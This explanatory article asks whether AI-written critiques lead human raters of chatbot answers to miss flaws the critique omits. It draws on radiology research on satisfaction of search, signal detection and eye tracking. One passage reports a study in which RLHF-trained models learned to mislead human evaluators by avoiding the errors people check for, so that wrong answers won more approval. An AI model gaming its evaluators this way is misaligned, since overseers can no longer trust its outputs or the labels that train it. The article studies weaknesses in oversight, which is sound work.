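# Does a Pointed-Out Flaw Make Human Evaluators Stop Looking for Others?

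## Rating AI answers with a critic's help, and the worry from radiology

Developers train AI chatbots partly on thousands of human judgments, in which a person reads two or more answers to the same request and records which is best. Long or technical answers are hard to check, so some developers have begun to give these people a critique, in which another AI model lists alleged flaws in an answer. A critique can point out a flaw that a person would have missed. It is less clear whether it also makes people miss the flaws it leaves out. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, where doctors have long known that a reader who finds one abnormality in an X-ray may overlook another.

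*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, introduced a critique-writing model called CriticGPT. It gives an example in which a user wants a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". One answer, A, checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". The code is short and easy to read but insecure, because a file in a folder named "/safedir-old" also passes the check. The critique in the paper pointed this out. If the critique had instead mentioned only that the error message doesn't give the path of the rejected file, the rater, who compares the answers, might agree that the message could be better but decide that this hardly matters. The rater might then pick A over a longer answer, B, that checks the folder correctly, without noticing the security problem in A. In that case, the poor error message would be a flagged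 flaw, meaning one that the critique mentions, and the faulty path check would be an unflagged flaw.

### How a choice becomes training

The rater's recorded choice, "A is better than B", is a preference label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe for using such labels. About 40 contractors worked on the project. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine answers, and every ranking broke down into pairs with a winner and a loser, so that nine answers gave 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model's estimate of the rater's choice is

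P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

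No step in this chain records why the rater chose A. The label raises the score of answers that resemble A, including those with the same faulty path check. One such label does little harm, since training still worked for Ouyang and colleagues even though their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Mistakes that many raters make in the same direction are more serious, because the reward model learns them as if they were real preferences.

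In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models against rewards that stood in for human approval. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) They then asked people to judge the models' answers, allowing three minutes for questions about a long passage and ten minutes for programs. The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programs. The programming model had learned, among other things, to make fewer of the errors that people typically check for. If critiques draw raters' attention away from some class of flaw, training could in principle increase approval of answers with those flaws in the same way.

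A developer might not notice if misleading critiques led to bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not detect that someone had swapped their recorded preferences, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics. Those labels went wrong for a different reason, but developers would have to detect both problems with the same metrics.

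Preference labels now cover a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers also train models on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, and use preference training largely for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify. Some labels come from AI models, and outsiders do not know how the leading companies balance human and AI labels. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives, so every answer in the comparison may be wrong. Raters often express their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

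### Why developers added critics

A critic is an AI model that writes critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues made an early case for using one in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They reasoned that if raters do not check answers carefully, a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain systematic flaws. A critic helps because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and labelers in their experiments found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help. Two years later OpenAI, which was starting to build critics into its labeling pipeline, gave another reason. As its chatbot became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for human trainers to spot.

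Unaided reviewers miss many flaws, even with time and experience. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the CriticGPT paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes per example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

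Fact-checking shows a similar gap. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, with web search allowed. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among several raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The researchers had not screened the raters for fact-checking skill, so experts might do better.

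There is a strong case that critics help with the flaws they catch, but no guarantee that they help with the rest. McAleese and colleagues recognized this and asked whether a critique that describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better or worse than one that lists two minor quibbles and omits the bug. The second closely resembles the critique in the file-opening case. To account for such omissions, they had contractors rate whether each critique left out any clear and severe problem. They also noted that training critics on ordinary answers is difficult partly because contractors may struggle to spot important issues that a critique misses. They raised this as a concern about their method but did not measure it.

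Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends model-written critiques as one way to strengthen human raters, but warns of a related problem. A rater who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the assistant. The layout of the rating screen could matter too, though Lambert notes that researchers have barely studied how small interface changes affect people's behaviour.

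### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s, two radiologists, Tuddenham and Smith, wrote about a related problem, in which readers found one abnormality in an image and missed another. They proposed that a reader who has found something feels satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops looking too soon. This supposed cause gave the effect its name, satisfaction of search. A later grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, credits the idea to papers by Tuddenham from 1961 and 1963 and to a 1967 work by Smith.

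Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, defines satisfaction of search, without assuming a cause, as a person being less likely to report target B after finding target A than if B had been there alone. The comparison with B alone is essential because some abnormalities are so faint that readers miss them whatever else the image contains. A missed second abnormality is evidence of satisfaction of search only if readers find the same abnormality more often when it appears alone.

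For decades nobody made that comparison under controlled conditions. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, reported the first laboratory experiment, in which adding a simulated nodule to an image made readers less accurate about the abnormalities already in it. The name “satisfaction of search” implies that readers stop looking once they have found something, but early tests found that radiologists did not spend less time on images with two abnormalities, according to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Psychologists have since preferred the neutral term “subsequent search misses”. However, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found that early stopping was a substantial cause of the effect in their own task.

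### Three effects that need separate evidence

The radiologist found the first abnormality, whereas the rater in the file-opening case only read about the first flaw. Someone who worries that critiques make raters overlook things could mean any of three effects.

Satisfaction of search, strictly speaking, doesn't require a critic. A rater reading answer A without a critique might notice the poor error message and then overlook the faulty path check. To show this, a researcher needs a matched set of versions of one answer that differ only in which flaws they contain. If raters without critiques catch the faulty path check more often in the version with a good error message, then finding the small flaw makes raters more likely to miss the large one.

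A flagged flaw can also draw attention away from an unflagged one before the rater has found anything. The critique directs the rater to the line with the error message, and the rater spends time there and keeps thinking about wording when the serious problem is security. This could happen even if finding a flaw unaided did not harm the rest of the search. But the flag could also help, because a rater who doesn't have to hunt for the small flaw may have more time and concentration left for the others. Experiments in which people find the first target themselves cannot show which of these happens. A test of this would need to keep both flaws in the answer and vary only whether the critique points out the small one.

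A rater may also assume that the critic checked the whole answer and that anything it didn't mention is fine. A critique that lists no problems at all invites the same inference, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose one answer in five contains a serious flaw, and the critic catches 80% of these flaws and never raises a false one. When the critic reports nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 20% to just under 5%. The rater goes wrong by treating 5% as zero, or by dropping a well-founded suspicion because the critic didn't flag the problem. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow what a machine flags, or fails to flag, where their own judgment would have been right. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance in their fact-checking task when they displayed the AI's verdicts and explanations, although that finding concerns what the AI asserted, not what it left out.

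The last two effects usually occur together, because a critique that flags the error message also doesn't mention the path check. A simple comparison of raters with and without critiques therefore can't separate them. One way to separate them is to tell raters beforehand that the critic checks only wording. Raters who believe this have no reason to take the lack of security comments as reassurance, so if they still miss the path check more often, distraction is the more likely cause. A critique with no entries isolates the other effect, because it contains no flagged flaw to distract raters.

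### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A rater may miss more flaws because they are worse at telling real flaws from harmless features, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, separates these two explanations. The first is a difference in sensitivity, which doesn't depend on how ready the rater is to report flaws, and the second is a difference in decision threshold. A hit is a real flaw that the rater reports, a miss is a real flaw that the rater passes over, and a false alarm is a report of a flaw where none exists.

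The counts below are invented. In each row the rater examines 100 passages with a serious unflagged flaw and 100 harmless passages.

| Situation | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Harmless passages left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| With critique, higher threshold | 60 | 40 | 8 | 92 |
| With critique, lower sensitivity | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Misses double in both rows with a critique. In the higher-threshold row, false alarms also fall. The rater can still tell flaws from harmless passages about as well as before, but has become more reluctant to report anything. In the lower-sensitivity row, the rater raises as many false alarms as before but finds fewer real flaws, and so has become worse at telling flaws from harmless passages.

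The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. Without a critique, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. In the higher-threshold row it is 0.25 − (−1.41), again about 1.7, and in the lower-sensitivity row it is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1.

Raters who rely too much on a critic's silence could show either pattern. One rater may see the faulty path check, feel unsure and not report it because the critic didn't flag it. Another may never read that line carefully. Clearer instructions, or pay that rewards reporting doubts, might help the first rater but would do little for the second, who never saw the problem. Researchers cannot tell these two raters apart if they count only the flaws people found and ignore their false reports.

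## Showing that one found target hides another

Radiologists often overlook the second abnormality in an image, but that alone doesn't show that finding the first contributed to the miss. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) illustrates satisfaction of search with figures from a bone X-ray study by Ashman and colleagues. In cases with several abnormalities, readers detected about 78% of the first findings but only about 40% of the second and third.

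The later findings may have been harder to see. Readers tend to notice the most obvious abnormality first, so the remaining ones are fainter on average. Suppose one fracture is so obvious that 78% of readers find it on any X-ray, and another is so faint that only 40% do. These readers would produce Ashman's figures even if finding the obvious fracture did not affect their search for the faint one.

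Readers can find the second fracture less often than the first even when the two are equally visible, if "first" means whichever one the reader reports first. Suppose an X-ray shows two fractures and the reader has a 60% chance of finding each, whether or not they find the other. The reader will find at least one on 84% of such X-rays (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and both on 36% (0.6 × 0.6). A researcher would then record a rate of 84% for first findings and 36% for second findings, even though finding one fracture didn't make the reader less likely to find the other.

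Wolfe's definition requires a comparison with the same abnormality on its own, but Ashman's study couldn't make that comparison using the same images. In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues cite the study as a rare example in radiology of comparing images that weren't identical.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Berbaum and colleagues addressed this problem in their 1990 nodule experiment by using matched sets of X-rays. They took chest X-rays that showed real abnormalities and made a second version of each by adding a simulated lung nodule, a small round spot, in a different place. The real abnormality was identical in both versions, and the researchers analyzed only what readers reported about it. Adamo and colleagues explain that the experiment used nodules because few other abnormalities looked realistic when simulated.

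The readers also rated their confidence, which let the researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of real abnormalities a reader reports against the share of false alarms, as the reader's threshold goes from strict to lenient. A reader who only becomes more cautious moves along the same curve, but one who gets worse at telling abnormalities from normal anatomy has a lower curve. The average area under the readers' curves was smaller when the nodule was present (p = 0.025). If the nodule had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in forty. The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the responses into a single curve, with p = 0.08 for the area and p = 0.047 for a second measure of accuracy.

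*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, by Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), reported a different result 25 years later. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images contained some other abnormality. The added nodule did not significantly affect how accurately the radiologists detected the other abnormalities (p = 0.93), but it raised their decision threshold, making them more reluctant to report them (p < 0.001). They spent about as long on each image with the nodule as without it (p = 0.58), so the researchers concluded that the reluctance didn't come from searching less.

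The researchers then reanalyzed the older film studies with similar modern methods. Those readers had lost accuracy, as the original papers reported, but their thresholds had also risen, which nobody had noticed at the time. It isn't clear why the loss of accuracy has since disappeared, but the researchers suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017) describes a further test of whether the threshold shift would recur, with 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. According to the review by Adamo and colleagues, the later studies with digital chest images mostly fit the threshold pattern, in which hits and false alarms both fall.

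### Faces hidden in forest scenes

Studies that use medical images require trained readers, who are hard to recruit in large numbers, and researchers can alter the images only in limited ways. Hollingworth and colleagues (2026) therefore devised a task that resembles reading an X-ray but can be done by anyone. They asked people to find "ghosts in the forest", semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest or jungle.

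The researchers blended two faces into each of 36 scenes and softened the edges so that no outline revealed them. They used software to measure how closely a face resembled each patch of the scene, then put the faint face where the resemblance was strong and the obvious face where it was weaker. Each scene had three versions, one with both faces, one with only the obvious face and one with only the faint face. Every participant saw each scene once, and the researchers rotated the versions among three groups of participants. They added 24 other scenes, half with a single obvious face and half with none, so only 12 of the 60 scenes each person saw contained two faces.

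Participants knew that each scene could contain zero, one or two faces. When they spotted a face, they clicked on it, rated their confidence that it was there, and said whether it looked happy or angry. They then kept searching until they chose to end the trial. They had been told to aim to finish all 60 scenes within half an hour. During practice, they saw an error message if they clicked in the wrong place.

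Sixty lay people took part online. They found the faint face in 58.3% of scenes when it was alone and in 48.1% when an obvious face was also there. Each person saw 12 scenes of each kind, so on average they missed a little over one more faint face when an obvious one was present. They found 95% of the obvious faces with or without a faint one.

To see whether people gave up sooner after finding one face, the researchers compared scenes in which people had missed the faint face. When it was the only face, people searched for an average of 16.5 seconds before giving up. When they had found an obvious face in the same scene, they gave up after 12.8 seconds of searching. The second figure excludes the time people spent clicking on the obvious face and answering questions about it. With that time included, they spent 16.9 seconds on both kinds of scene. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that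 radiology studies have usually measured total inspection time. The chest studies, which found no change in time, may therefore have missed some early stopping.

People also differed widely in how long they kept looking after a find, from an average of 2.4 seconds for the quickest person to 21.2 for the most persistent. The researchers measured this on scenes with only an obvious face, to keep it independent of performance on the two-face scenes. People who kept looking longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54), and the presence of an obvious face reduced their detection of faint ones less (−0.32). The second correlation is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people. Neither correlation proves that stopping early caused the misses, since persistent searchers may be more careful in other ways too.

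It is harder to say whether the lay people's threshold had risen. They clicked on a place with no face in 4.6% of one-face scenes and 3.2% of two-face scenes. This slight fall could reflect greater caution, but people who stop early also make fewer clicks of every kind, so counts of hits and false alarms can't separate the two explanations. The confidence ratings help a little. If people had become more cautious, they should have dropped mainly their doubtful reports, which would have raised their average confidence in the faint faces they still reported. On a five-point scale, that average was 3.35 when the faint face was alone and 3.47 when it was beside an obvious one, which is not a reliable difference.

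The researchers ran a shorter version of the experiment with 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. The radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that were alone and 50.0% of those beside an obvious face. Like the lay people, they gave up sooner after finding the obvious face, at 21.2 seconds instead of 31.9. Because of a programming error, the shorter time includes the few seconds they took to report the obvious face, so the real difference was probably larger. The drop in detection was bigger than for the lay people, but this comparison is weak because each radiologist saw only six scenes of each kind, and the researchers had calculated that they would need about 40 participants to detect the effect reliably.

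Time pressure may have encouraged early stopping. It probably mattered more for the radiologists, who used 26.9 of the 30 seconds available per scene, than for the lay people, who used 18.6. The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they had not publicly committed to their analyses beforehand. They caution that only a study with radiologists and real medical images can settle what happens in radiology.

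The rarity of two-face scenes may also have enlarged the effect. In an earlier experiment, described in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, Hollingworth and Niu varied how often images contained two targets. As they had predicted, people missed more second targets when such images were rare. Raters who know from experience that long AI answers often have several flaws may have more reason to keep looking.

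### Correcting for which target came first

The drop from 58.3% to 48.1% is based on every two-face scene, including those in which people found the faint face first or missed the obvious one. But satisfaction of search concerns what happens after a person finds one target, so many researchers have kept only the trials in which a person found the obvious target first or found only that target.

In the forest study, lay people found the obvious face and then the faint one in 41.1% of two-face scenes, and only the obvious one in 48.3%. The naive detection rate after a first find is therefore 41.1 / (41.1 + 48.3), or 46.0%. Hollingworth and colleagues calculated the rate for each person and averaged the results to get 46.2%.

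Comparing this naive rate with the 58.3% for faint faces alone is unfair and can produce an apparent effect where none exists, as Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. When a person spots the faint face first, it is often because that face happened to be easy to see on that occasion. The naive rate leaves out these successes but keeps the failures, whereas the rate for faint faces alone includes all the easy finds.

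Becker and colleagues worked out what the naive rate would be if finding the obvious target had no effect on the search for the faint one:

expected rate = (P × F) / (P × F + 1 − P)

P is the share of faint targets that people find when no other target is present, which was 0.583 for the lay people. F is the share of scenes with both targets found in which people found the obvious one first. People found both faces in 46.7% of two-face scenes (41.1% with the obvious face first and 5.6% with the faint face first), so F is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88.

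To illustrate the formula, take 1,000 two-face scenes in which people find the obvious face, and assume that finding it doesn't make them less likely to find the faint one. They will also find the faint face in 583 scenes and miss it in 417. They find the obvious face first in 513 (88%) of those 583. The naive calculation excludes the other 70, in which they find the faint face first, leaving 513 successes in 930 scenes, or 55.2%. Hollingworth and colleagues did the calculation person by person and got 55.4%.

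| Detection of the faint face | Lay people | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in the scene | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Beside an obvious face, all scenes | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Only scenes where the obvious face was the first or only find (naive rate) | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Naive rate to expect if the first find had no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |

The lay people's naive gap is 12.1 points (58.3 − 46.2). Selection accounts for 2.9 of these, or about a quarter, and the remaining 9.2 points are evidence of a real effect (p = 0.003). Correcting for selection reduces the radiologists' gap from 21.1 to 18.9 points.

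The result depends on where P comes from. Becker and colleagues take it from trials in which the faint target is alone. A 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues gives a version of the formula that uses the detection rate from two-target trials instead. For the lay people's data, that version would give a P of 0.481 and an expected rate of about 45%, slightly below the 46.2% that people achieved. The effect would seem to disappear, but only because the lower value of P already reflects it.

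The correction is small in the forest study because participants nearly always found the obvious face first. If they had found it first every time, F would be 1 and no correction would be needed. Selection distorts the results much more when either target may be found first. Becker and colleagues showed this in two experiments of their own, in which 59 students searched for the letters O and T among similar shapes. The usual calculation showed a significant effect in both experiments, but no effect remained after the correction. The students had detected each letter about as often when the other was present as when it appeared alone.

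An effect did survive Becker's correction in letter-search data that Adamo's group published in 2019, where one letter was much easier to see than the other. The usual method measured an effect of 1.63 standard deviations. Becker's correction reduced it to 0.95, or to 0.79 with a variant that estimates F from search times on single-target trials.

Adamo's group had tried to remove the same bias with matched sets. Whenever they left out a two-letter display because the person found the faint letter first, they also left out the matching display with the faint letter alone. This reduced the effect only to 1.50. The method works if the display itself determines which letter is easier to find, so Becker and colleagues checked whether it does. People found the faint letter first in about 28% of the two-letter displays. In fewer than half of these, the same person had also found the faint letter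 faster than the obvious one when each appeared alone. Much of what makes a target easy to find evidently changes from moment to moment, for example with the person's alertness. Matched sets therefore make the images comparable, but they can't undo the bias from selecting trials by what the person found first.

Selection has also affected conclusions in radiology. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues used 46 cases with a subtle fracture. In one condition, another X-ray of the same patient showed a further fracture. The researchers reported that readers detected the subtle fractures less accurately in cases where they had reported the added one. Becker and colleagues point out that, by the paper's own account, the effect was not significant across all cases. It became significant only after the researchers restricted the analysis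 to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the added fracture. The 1990 chest study doesn't have this weakness, because Berbaum's group assessed detection of the real abnormalities regardless of what readers found first.

Becker and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest comparison, which is how often people find a target when it appears alone versus beside another, without discarding any trials. If the rate doesn't drop when another target is present, there is no evidence of an effect to correct. The forest study did find a drop. The same check would suit an experiment with flaws planted in AI answers, where raters may well find the flaws in any order.

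### Lesions in simulated mammograms

The largest drop in these studies comes from breast imaging, but much of it may be due to selection. For *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) used software to generate images of breast tissue and insert up to two lesions, which were masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). Each of the 15 matched sets had one image with two lesions and two images with one lesion each. The participants were 34 people with experience of breast imaging, recruited at a radiology conference, and 42 students with none. They had no time limit per image.

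Participants found 52.2% of the lesions when they appeared alone but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they were second in an image, a drop of 22.6 points. The researchers used the matching method that Becker's group had criticized, and its flaw matters more here than in the forest study because neither lesion was designed to be obvious. If both were equally easy to find, each would be found first half the time and F would be 0.5. With P at 0.522, Becker's formula then gives an expected rate of about 35% even if finding the first lesion had no effect. Roughly 17 of the 22.6 points would therefore come from selection and only about 6 from finding the first lesion. The real effect may be larger, because the 52.2% covers only lesions that participants had not found first in the two-lesion images. These were probably harder than average, and a higher P would raise the expected rate.

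Participants clicked on healthy tissue in more than half of the one-lesion images, but in only 41% (students) and 34% (experienced readers) of the two-lesion images. These false alarms fell along with hits, as they would if participants had become more cautious. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants knew that an image held at most two lesions, so someone who had clicked on one real lesion and one harmless spot had a reason to stop.

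Experience made no measurable difference to the overall hit rates (p = 0.77) or to the size of the drop (p = 0.97). Training may still help in practice, because the images reused a single mass and a single calcification, which probably helped the students, and nobody had tested how realistic the images were compared with real mammograms.

The two groups did differ in which second lesions they missed. Students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first, but only 18.9% of those of the other kind. Experienced readers found about the same share of each (29.4% and 29.8%), although they too took longer to find a second lesion of the other kind.

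## Working out why the second target is missed

A person may miss a second target because they never look at it, or they may look straight at it and still not report it. These need different remedies, so researchers track eye movements during the search to tell them apart.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

The eyes jump about four times a second and pause, or fixate, after each jump. People see fine detail only near the point where they fixate. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used these fixations to sort the lung nodules that clinicians missed on chest X-rays into three types of error, as Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the person noticed anything. In a decision error, they stay on the target for a long time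 or keep returning to it, but the person doesn't report it. About 30% of the clinicians' misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

Similarly, a rater checking the file-opening code might never read the line with the path check, skim it without seeing the problem, or wonder about it and decide it is probably fine.

Recognition errors can be surprisingly large. Drew's team asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans, which are stacks of image slices, for small white nodules. The team inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. They spent nearly six seconds on those slices, and their eyes rested on the gorilla for an average of a third of a second.

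Researchers separate recognition errors from decision errors by adding up how long a person's gaze stayed on the target and comparing the total with a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is one second, a miss after 0.8 seconds counts as a recognition error and a miss after 1.2 seconds as a decision error. Adamo and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that a single cut-off can misclassify misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. A reader who needs two seconds to recognize a faint shadow, but looks at it for only 1.2, would be counted as having rejected something they never recognized. Berbaum's group instead had radiologists talk aloud as they read, which revealed what they were consciously considering. Fewer of the misses counted as decision errors by this method than by the cut-off.

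The boundary of search errors is uncertain too, because people can see some things without looking directly at them. Researchers have to choose how close the gaze must come to a target before they count it as looked at, and those who allow a greater distance will count fewer search errors in the same recordings. According to Wu and Wolfe, radiologists in one study detected faint nodules best within 3.5 degrees of the point of fixation. In another, which showed X-rays for only 0.3 seconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees away. A review of lung-cancer reading, *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, puts the useful field at 5 degrees for chest X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT.

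Asking people where they looked is much less reliable than tracking their eyes. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked. Raters may be just as unreliable if a developer asks them afterwards which lines they read.

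### Where people looked before they missed

In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, Samuel and colleagues (1995) tracked the eyes of eight radiologists as they read chest images containing simulated nodules and real abnormalities. The radiologists were worse at detecting nodules when the image also contained a real abnormality (p < 0.005), but the nodules didn't make them worse at detecting the real abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues report that the radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. However, the radiologists gave a missed nodule prolonged attention only if the image contained no real abnormality. Samuel's team concluded that obvious abnormalities capture attention and make readers less vigilant for subtle ones.

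Berbaum's group got a different result when it measured attention to the real abnormalities. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), 20 radiologists read ten chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Nine of the X-rays contained a real abnormality, and the radiologists found fewer of these when the nodule was present. Yet they gazed at the ones they missed for about as long with a nodule (7.80 seconds) as without one (7.45 seconds). In another comparison, they spent about as long on abnormalities they missed when a nodule was present (9.4 seconds) as on those they detected when there was none (9.5 seconds). By any ordinary cut-off for gaze time, these misses would be decision errors. But the researchers timed gaze on the region around each abnormality, so some of those seconds may have gone to normal anatomy nearby.

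The two studies may differ because the radiologists were missing different things. A small nodule is easy to overlook, whereas a reader may study a larger area of unusual tissue and judge it normal. In other studies, too, the kind of miss varied with the kind of image. Adamo and colleagues note that when the first find was a major fracture, readers had looked at every further fracture they missed. Wu and Wolfe report that in some abdominal examinations, readers mostly hadn't looked in the right place.

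When people miss a target in a simple laboratory display, they are much more likely than radiologists to have never looked at it. Cain's team tracked the eyes of untrained people as they searched for faint letter Ts among Ls. Adamo and colleagues say that people in this study never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Wu and Wolfe put these search errors at 37.8%, and separately count another 24.3% of misses that Cain's team attributed to an overloaded memory. Both figures for search errors are well above the roughly 10% in Samuel's chest images. Adamo and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, while the letters could be anywhere, and because a person who looks at a T can easily tell it from an L.

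Search errors may also make up a larger share of misses when people can see only part of the material at once. In *Searching in Three Dimensions*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) found that radiologists scrolling through chest CT scans had often never looked at the lesions they missed. The researchers suggested that a reader who pauses on a slice may overestimate how much of it they have searched. A rater scrolling through a long answer could make the same mistake, so Samuel's 90% may overstate how often raters look at the flaws they miss.

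Gaze records are hard to interpret unless the images form matched sets. In *Visual Analysis of Panoramic Radiographs among Pediatric Dental Residents Using Eye-Tracking Technology*, Bhadila, Alsharif and colleagues (2023) found that 30 trainee dentists looked less at abnormalities when an X-ray showed several affected areas of the jaw than when it showed only one. The X-rays came from different patients with different abnormalities, so this result may not mean that the trainees' attention was divided. The trainees also located about the same share of abnormalities in both groups of X-rays (72.1% and 71.0%).

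### Stopping early

The oldest explanation, in its simplest form, is that people stop searching once they find one target. If so, they should finish sooner when an image contains two targets, because finding either one ends the search. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten readers and found that they spent the same total time on images with two lesions, one lesion or none. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the added nodule after 18 seconds and the real abnormality after 25, and made their false reports at around 33.

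These times show that readers kept searching after the first find, but not that they searched as thoroughly. In the forest study, lay people's early stopping appeared only when the researchers excluded the time spent reporting finds. Berbaum's group attributed the effect partly to readers deciding to stop searching. The group also found that interrupting readers to record the times made them less accurate, so the method changed the behavior being measured.

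Samuel's team found that radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities. But Adamo and colleagues caution that the radiologists had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of them, so it isn't clear how long they would have kept looking.

CT scans allow a finer test, because researchers can measure how long each slice was on screen. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (2013), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues used 70 chest scans, half with subtle abnormalities, and showed each with and without added nodules. Eighteen trainee radiologists read this set, and another 14 read a revised set in which some abnormalities were easier to see. When nodules were added, the readers spent less time on stretches of slices that contained no abnormality. They missed more of the other abnormalities but raised fewer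 false alarms, and their ability to tell abnormal from normal tissue didn't change.

The CT readers therefore both searched less and reported less. As in the forest study, either greater caution or a shorter search could explain the fall in reports. Berbaum and colleagues favored neglect as the explanation, and compared the result with earlier work on abdominal X-rays taken with a contrast dye, which makes some organs stand out. Adamo and colleagues report that readers missed more second abnormalities on these X-rays than on plain ones. The researchers who found this suspected that the bright areas had drawn readers' attention away from the rest of the image.

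Evidence from individual differences also supports early stopping as an explanation. In a 2018 letter-search study by Adamo's group, people who spent less time searching after a first find missed more second targets, even after the researchers accounted for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task. But Cain's team found that people rarely stopped searching immediately after the first find. If early stopping matters, it usually means searching for somewhat less time rather than stopping immediately.

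### Expecting nothing more

How long people keep searching depends partly on whether they expect to find anything else. Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked people, just after a first find, whether they expected a second target. Those who more often expected one also searched for longer, according to Adamo and colleagues. This is a correlation, and persistent people may just be more optimistic. Hollingworth and Niu's experiment is stronger evidence because they controlled how often second targets appeared. People missed more of them when they were rare.

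Stopping sooner can be a sensible response to what a person has learned about the images. In the forest study, only a third of the scenes with an obvious face also contained a faint one, compared with half of the scenes without an obvious face. A participant who had learned these frequencies had good reason to search for less time after finding an obvious face. A rater who seldom sees two serious flaws in one answer could form the same habit. The rater would then save time on most answers but miss the second serious flaw in the few that have one.

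### Searching for more of the same

Finding one target may also change what a person looks for. According to the perceptual set theory, the person then notices similar targets faster and is more likely to miss different ones. The best evidence comes from simulated baggage screening, where Biggs's team used nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item. Adamo and colleagues write that people missed fewer second items when the two had the same color or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and missed the fewest when the items were identical, such as two pistols.

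The category result is the most relevant to raters. Bullets don't look much like a gun, so meaning as well as appearance seems to have guided people's search. A rater who has just noted a clumsy sentence could likewise start looking for other style problems, even though flaws in text have no common color or shape.

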